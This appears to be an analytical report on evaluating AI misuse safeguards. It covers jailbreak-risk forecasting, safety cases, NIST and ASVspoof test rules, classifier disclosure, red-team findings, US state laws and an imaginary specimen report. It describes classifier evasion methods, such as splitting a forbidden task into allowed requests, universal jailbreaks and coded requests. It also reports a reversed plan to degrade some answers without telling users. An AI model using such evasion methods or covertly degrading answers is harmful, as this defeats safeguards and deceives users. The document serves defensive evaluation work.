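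They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities approximately follows a power law. An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts:

| Group of prompts | Elicitation probability that the group exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
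| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast depends on the exponent continuing to shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, which makes the result sensitive to the choice of prompts.

The same line gives forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts a service will receive. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability exceeds some level, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every prompt once. It can be high even when each prompt's probability is low. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the aggregate risk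 is 63%.

The test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the results for up to 90,000. The forecast of the worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts was too low in 72%. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. These forecasts are poor by ordinary standards, but still informative when the alternative is a test that found no failures.

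In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling many answers. A smaller experiment with sampled answers gave similarly accurate forecasts. They studied language models, but a developer could also measure how often a model and its classifier together let a harmful answer through.

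The method has two limits. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but a service with 10 million conversations a day handles ten thousand times as many as a test of 1,000. They also assumed that prompts in service come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. If somebody publishes a jailbreak, the new prompts no longer follow the trend fitted to the test prompts. The forecast is therefore better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to determined attackers.

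### From attackers' effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The argument uses the time an attacker needs to get around the safeguards, rather than a miss rate, to estimate how many people would persist that long.

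The developer first hires attackers and gives them a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. The developer records how many requests each attacker has fulfilled after each hour of work. Attackers keep their accounts throughout the test, but they learn when they would have lost one, and the developer adds the time it would take to get a new one. A separate team measures that time.

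The next step is to convert time into harm. For each of three situations (no assistant, an unguarded assistant and a guarded one), the developer calculates:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

The average is over how long different people are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues assume that the safeguards change only how long a novice takes to get a given set of answers, not what the novice can achieve with them. The added risk, or uplift, is the expected harm with the guarded assistant minus the expected harm without an assistant.

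Suppose 20 novices a year start such a project, and each one who completes it has a 10% chance of success. With an unguarded assistant the project takes 60 days, and half the novices persist that long, which gives one success a year. Safeguards add 90 days, and only a tenth of novices persist for the full 150, which gives 0.2 successes a year. If novices without any assistant would manage 0.1, the uplift from the safeguarded assistant is 0.1 successes a year, multiplied by the damage each success causes.

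By this standard, some test results are less reassuring than they look. On Anthropic's older system, attackers took an average of 27 hours, or less than four working days, to find each method that got it to answer all eight forbidden questions. That would hardly discourage someone prepared to spend 60 days. A novice would probably take much longer than a hired specialist, unless a specialist had already published a method.

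Clymer and colleagues simulated such a sudden failure. In their example, risk rises quickly after a universal jailbreak appears and eventually levels off, but it takes three months to pass the acceptable level. Their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. To notice the failure, the developer keeps paying attackers after launch and has them search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks.

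The simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. This is doubtful, since an easy method could attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried, which would shorten the three months. The model also treats attempts as independent. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of successes if the individual probabilities are right, but it changes how they are distributed. An average of 0.2 successes a year could mean one every five years or five in a single year out of 25, and a limit on expected harm permits both.

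Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is better than no model. Its main advantage over a miss rate is that a critic can see which number to dispute, such as how many novices would persist for 150 days. The model works best for projects that take weeks and need many answers. A month's delay would be far too long if a few requests could cause serious harm within days, and they leave that case unsolved.

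## Who should run the test, and what should be published?

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer tests its own safeguards and decides whether the result is good enough. In the voice evaluations, teams build the detectors, but NIST or the ASVspoof organisers choose the test data, hold the answer key and calculate the scores.

### The rules and what they prevent

Participants in NIST's 2024 evaluation ran their systems on their own computers, so companies didn't have to hand over their software, but NIST couldn't watch what they did with the recordings. NIST's rules cover the main ways to get a good score without building a good detector.

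| Rule in NIST's 2024 evaluation | Distortion it prevents |
|---|---|
| NIST withholds the answers | Teams tune their systems to the test |
| Systems must score each trial without using the others | A system learns from the rest of the test, which it couldn't do in service |
| Nobody may listen to the recordings or transcribe them | Human judgement passes for software |
| Every team must enter a system trained only on a common set of speech | A team with more data appears to have a better method |
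| Teams must score every recording | Teams skip the difficult ones |
| Each team designates one primary system | A team enters several and reports the luckiest |
| NIST supplies the scoring script | Differences in calculation look like differences in performance |
| Teams get their results only after describing their system | Nobody can explain or reproduce a good score |

NIST relies largely on trust to enforce the ban on listening, although it excludes rule-breakers from later evaluations. The second rule would need to change for chat services, which can legitimately use a person's earlier conversations to judge the latest one. Each trial could instead be an account's whole history, and classifiers would not be allowed to use information from one account to judge another.

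Teams could also enter systems trained on any data they liked. Greenberg and colleagues found that unrestricted data improved performance significantly, which nobody could have measured without the restricted systems for comparison. The ASVspoof organisers had a further reason to separate the two conditions, because a large pre-trained speech model may have learned from the same recordings that the attackers used to make their fakes. *ASVspoof 5* therefore allowed such models only in the open condition, and only if their training data didn't overlap with the test data.

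NIST also requires every team to present its system at a workshop, so the others learn how it works. Participants may publish their own results, but they may not advertise their rank or compare themselves with named rivals without written consent. Without these limits, a company that expected a mediocre result would have good reason to stay away, and the evaluation would include only the most confident entrants.

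Withholding the answers isn't enough if teams can submit repeatedly, because each score reveals something about the answers. In the fifth ASVspoof challenge, teams could submit four times a day during a progress phase of more than five weeks, which allowed over 150 attempts, each scored on a subset of the test set. Each team then had a single final submission. According to *ASVspoof 5*, the organisers scored it on the whole test set, but on the competition website they had promised to score it on the remaining trials. Scoring only the remaining trials is the better design, because teams, including the winners of the open condition, had already tuned their systems on the subset.

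### What the rules cost

The first drawback is delay, because AI companies update their products much faster than NIST runs an evaluation. NIST published its plan in June 2024, ran the evaluation from late September and held the workshop in December. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a new model on 9 June, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its second successor on 9 November. In between, the company released version 5.1 and, as Constantin reports, loosened the biology safeguards. On NIST's timetable, the tested model would have had two successors before the workshop began.

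A shared test also has to be artificial in some respects. All the genuine speech in the fifth ASVspoof challenge came from people reading English audiobooks. The organisers later asked the five best teams in the open condition to run their systems on samples from four older ASVspoof datasets and on recordings found online, and four of the teams agreed. Their systems had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of the challenge data, but 19 of the 20 results on the other samples were above 10%, and the worst was 26.6%.

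Anonymity helps to attract entrants but makes the results much less useful to buyers. A bank can learn from them how good the technology is, but often not whose product to buy. NIST's summary leaves out the participants' names, and each team may reveal only its own. ASVspoof identifies teams by codes such as T45. In the open condition for countermeasures, 13 of the 34 entries have no code because those teams supplied no valid description.

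Finally, entrants work on what the organisers score. The ASVspoof ranking did not include calibration, and many leading teams neglected it. The organisers are now considering a main measure that includes it. The ranking also did not include the amount of computation a system used, and the winner of the combined track used 12 countermeasures alongside its speaker verifier. A contest between safety classifiers should score computation, since a service has to run its classifier on every message.

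### What developers publish about safety classifiers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a cascade, modelled on Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier, that blocks help with cyberattacks. The table compares the card's description of this system with two research papers from the same year.

| | Anthropic's system card | Cunningham and colleagues | Tehabsim and colleagues |
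|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Not given | Set to flag 0.1% of WildChat | Set to flag 1% or 5% of harmless prompts |
| Test population | Harmful examples and samples of cyber-related traffic | WildChat, a month of real traffic and hired attackers | Real users' prompts and published jailbreaks |
| False flags | Share of defensive work blocked | Flag rate on all traffic | False-flag rate on harmless prompts |
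| Detection | All categories of harm combined | Serious vulnerabilities per attempt | Rate for each of 12 attack families |

Academic researchers testing other people's detectors published the most useful figures, though none of those detectors protects a large service.

Anthropic states that its classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful examples, meaning they detected essentially all of them, but doesn't say in the text how many there were. If there were 60 and the classifiers missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. With 3,000, the limit would be 0.1%. Anthropic does report uncertainty elsewhere in the card, such as a margin of 0.08 percentage points on the 99.53% of harmful requests that the model handled safely on the company's website without the extra classifiers.

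The choice of test traffic can also hide misses. To test how the classifiers handle requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled conversations that its monitoring probes had selected, and a language model graded them. If those probes resemble the one in the first stage, attacks that get past the first stage are probably missing from the test too. A random sample of all traffic would avoid this problem but contain very few attacks.

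Figures in announcements and news reports are harder still to interpret. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That per-session rate includes both correct and false flags. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but this is little evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. These two numbers are not enough to calculate the service's miss rate or false-flag rate.

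Developers could publish more detail without much extra work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open classifier that names the rule a prompt appears to break and gives its confidence. A developer can use this output to count misses and false flags for each rule. These counts wouldn't replace results by attack family, because each rule covers a subject, such as malware, rather than a method of attack.

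### What outside testers add

Anthropic hired several companies to attack Fable 5.1. One of them, Trajectory Labs, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one was a permitted repair of a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's reading is plausible, since no single request broke the rules. But splitting up a task is also an obvious way to evade a classifier, and Anthropic decided how to count these sessions when its own classifier was being tested. An outside scorer using criteria fixed beforehand would have been more convincing.

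Outside testers can learn more if the developer lets them switch safeguards off. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model with its biological classifiers on and off. The system refused every request for help in evading screening when the classifiers were on, but an early version of the model rarely refused when they were off, so the classifiers had been masking a weakness in the model. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test. Repeating the same test can't show whether the fix also works on different requests, but OpenAI might not have made it without the first result.

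SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access and a final report after 18 days, before the public release. Outside testing can therefore keep pace with product releases, at least for a narrow subject.

People without special access can measure some false flags. The unofficial *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counted how often Fable 5's classifier blocked harmless academic questions. It warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the rates describe only the day of the test. Such studies also work only when users can see that they were blocked. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's original plan to weaken some answers about developing advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reversed the decision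 within 48 hours. Under the original plan, users whose legitimate questions were flagged by mistake would have received worse answers without knowing there was a false flag to report.

### What governments ask for

Official guidance covers more than the laws do, but it is voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they achieve it, and plan further checks after release. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also covers measuring misuse risk, monitoring for misuse after release, and being open about that risk. Neither document sets up a common test like NIST's speaker evaluations. The UK institute also tests models itself, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the institute's evaluations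 of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model.

Three US states have laws on large developers of advanced AI. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California and New York both require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires a summary of each new model's catastrophic risk assessment. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

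A developer could comply with all three laws without publishing a miss rate or a false-flag rate for any classifier. None of the laws requires separate results for each attack family, a minimum number of test cases or a common test for all companies. The Illinois audits could lead to better figures, but an auditor checking whether a company follows its own framework needs an error rate only if the company promised one in that framework.

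### How much should developers keep secret?

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. If a classifier misses most attacks of one family and the developer names that family, attackers will know where to start. Skilled attackers might find the weakness anyway, but publication would help people who couldn't have found it themselves.

Most of the other figures are far less sensitive. A false-flag rate measures how often harmless users are flagged, which barely helps an attacker. The exact threshold is of little use to attackers who can't see the scores, and those who can see which requests get through can search for the limit by trial and error. The number of test cases, the source of the traffic and the width of the confidence intervals don't reveal how to evade the classifier. Keeping these figures secret mainly hurts customers, who can't legally or practically attack the service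 to find out how good it is.

A developer can immediately publish the highest miss rate for any family and withhold that family's name until it has repaired the weakness or a fixed deadline has passed. Regulators and auditors would get the name immediately. Without the deadline, a developer could withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely by never finishing the repair. Anthropic already separates public and confidential information in this way, and published its *Risk Report* (2026) with redactions.

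A sealed test would make the published figures more credible. In such a test, an outside laboratory writes the attacks, keeps them secret, runs them through the production system and scores the results. Before the test, it agrees with the developer on the scoring criteria and the format of the public report. The developer can add a reply to the report but can't prevent its publication.

Under this arrangement, a chat company would receive every test prompt on its own servers, as NIST's participants receive the recordings, and could train its next classifier on them. To guard against this, the laboratory can run a copy of the system on computers the developer can't access, or replace many of the attacks after each round. It should also allow only one scored run per version, as ASVspoof did in its final phase.

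The laboratory needs about 60,000 harmless conversations, but it can't easily collect that many because they are private. Instead, it can specify how the developer must draw the sample, then check the developer's records and a small selection of conversations from users who have consented. The developer should still run its own tests after every update, since the laboratory can't repeat a full test each time. The sealed test is most useful before major releases, when a bad result can still delay or change the product.

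### A specimen report

The following report describes an imaginary classifier on an imaginary chat service. The laboratory names three attack families that are already widely known and withholds the names of the two with the highest miss rates.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Complete cascade, version 3.2, as deployed on 5 October 2026 |
| Tester | An outside laboratory wrote the attacks and scored the results. The developer paid a fixed fee and had no veto over publication |
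| Labels | Published rules, version 5. Two reviewers checked all flagged test conversations, mixed with unflagged ones, without seeing the scores |
| Threshold | Fixed on 1 October for a false-flag budget of 0.05%. Only the laboratory knows the value |
| Harmless test | 120,000 conversations from September 2026, each from a different user |
| False flags in that test | 66, or 0.055% (95% interval: 0.043% to 0.070%) |
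| False flags on harmless conversations about biology and computer security | 240 of 10,000, or 2.4% (2.1% to 2.7%) |
| Flag rate in service | 0.056% of all conversations in October |
| Correct flags in service | 40 of 2,000 reviewed, or 2.0% (1.5% to 2.7%) |
| Estimated prevalence | About 1 in 75,000, if the classifier detects real attacks as often as the test attacks |
| Normalised cost | 0.57 if a miss is as bad as 100 false flags, 0.16 if it is as bad as 10,000 |
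| Limits | English only. The attackers couldn't adapt to this classifier. The intervals assume independent trials, so they may be too narrow |
| Valid until | The next change to the model, classifier or threshold, and no later than 5 April 2027 |

The laboratory tested 400 different harmful requests from each attack family. The developer had never seen examples of Family E.

| Attack family | Requests missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
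|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8 | 2% (1% to 4%) |
| Requests presented as fiction | 32 | 8% (6% to 11%) |
| Coded or translated requests | 60 | 15% (12% to 19%) |
| Family D, name withheld until 1 February 2027 | 116 | 29% (25% to 34%) |
| Family E, name withheld until 1 February 2027 | 104 | 26% (22% to 31%) |
| All five families | 320 of 2,000 | 16% |
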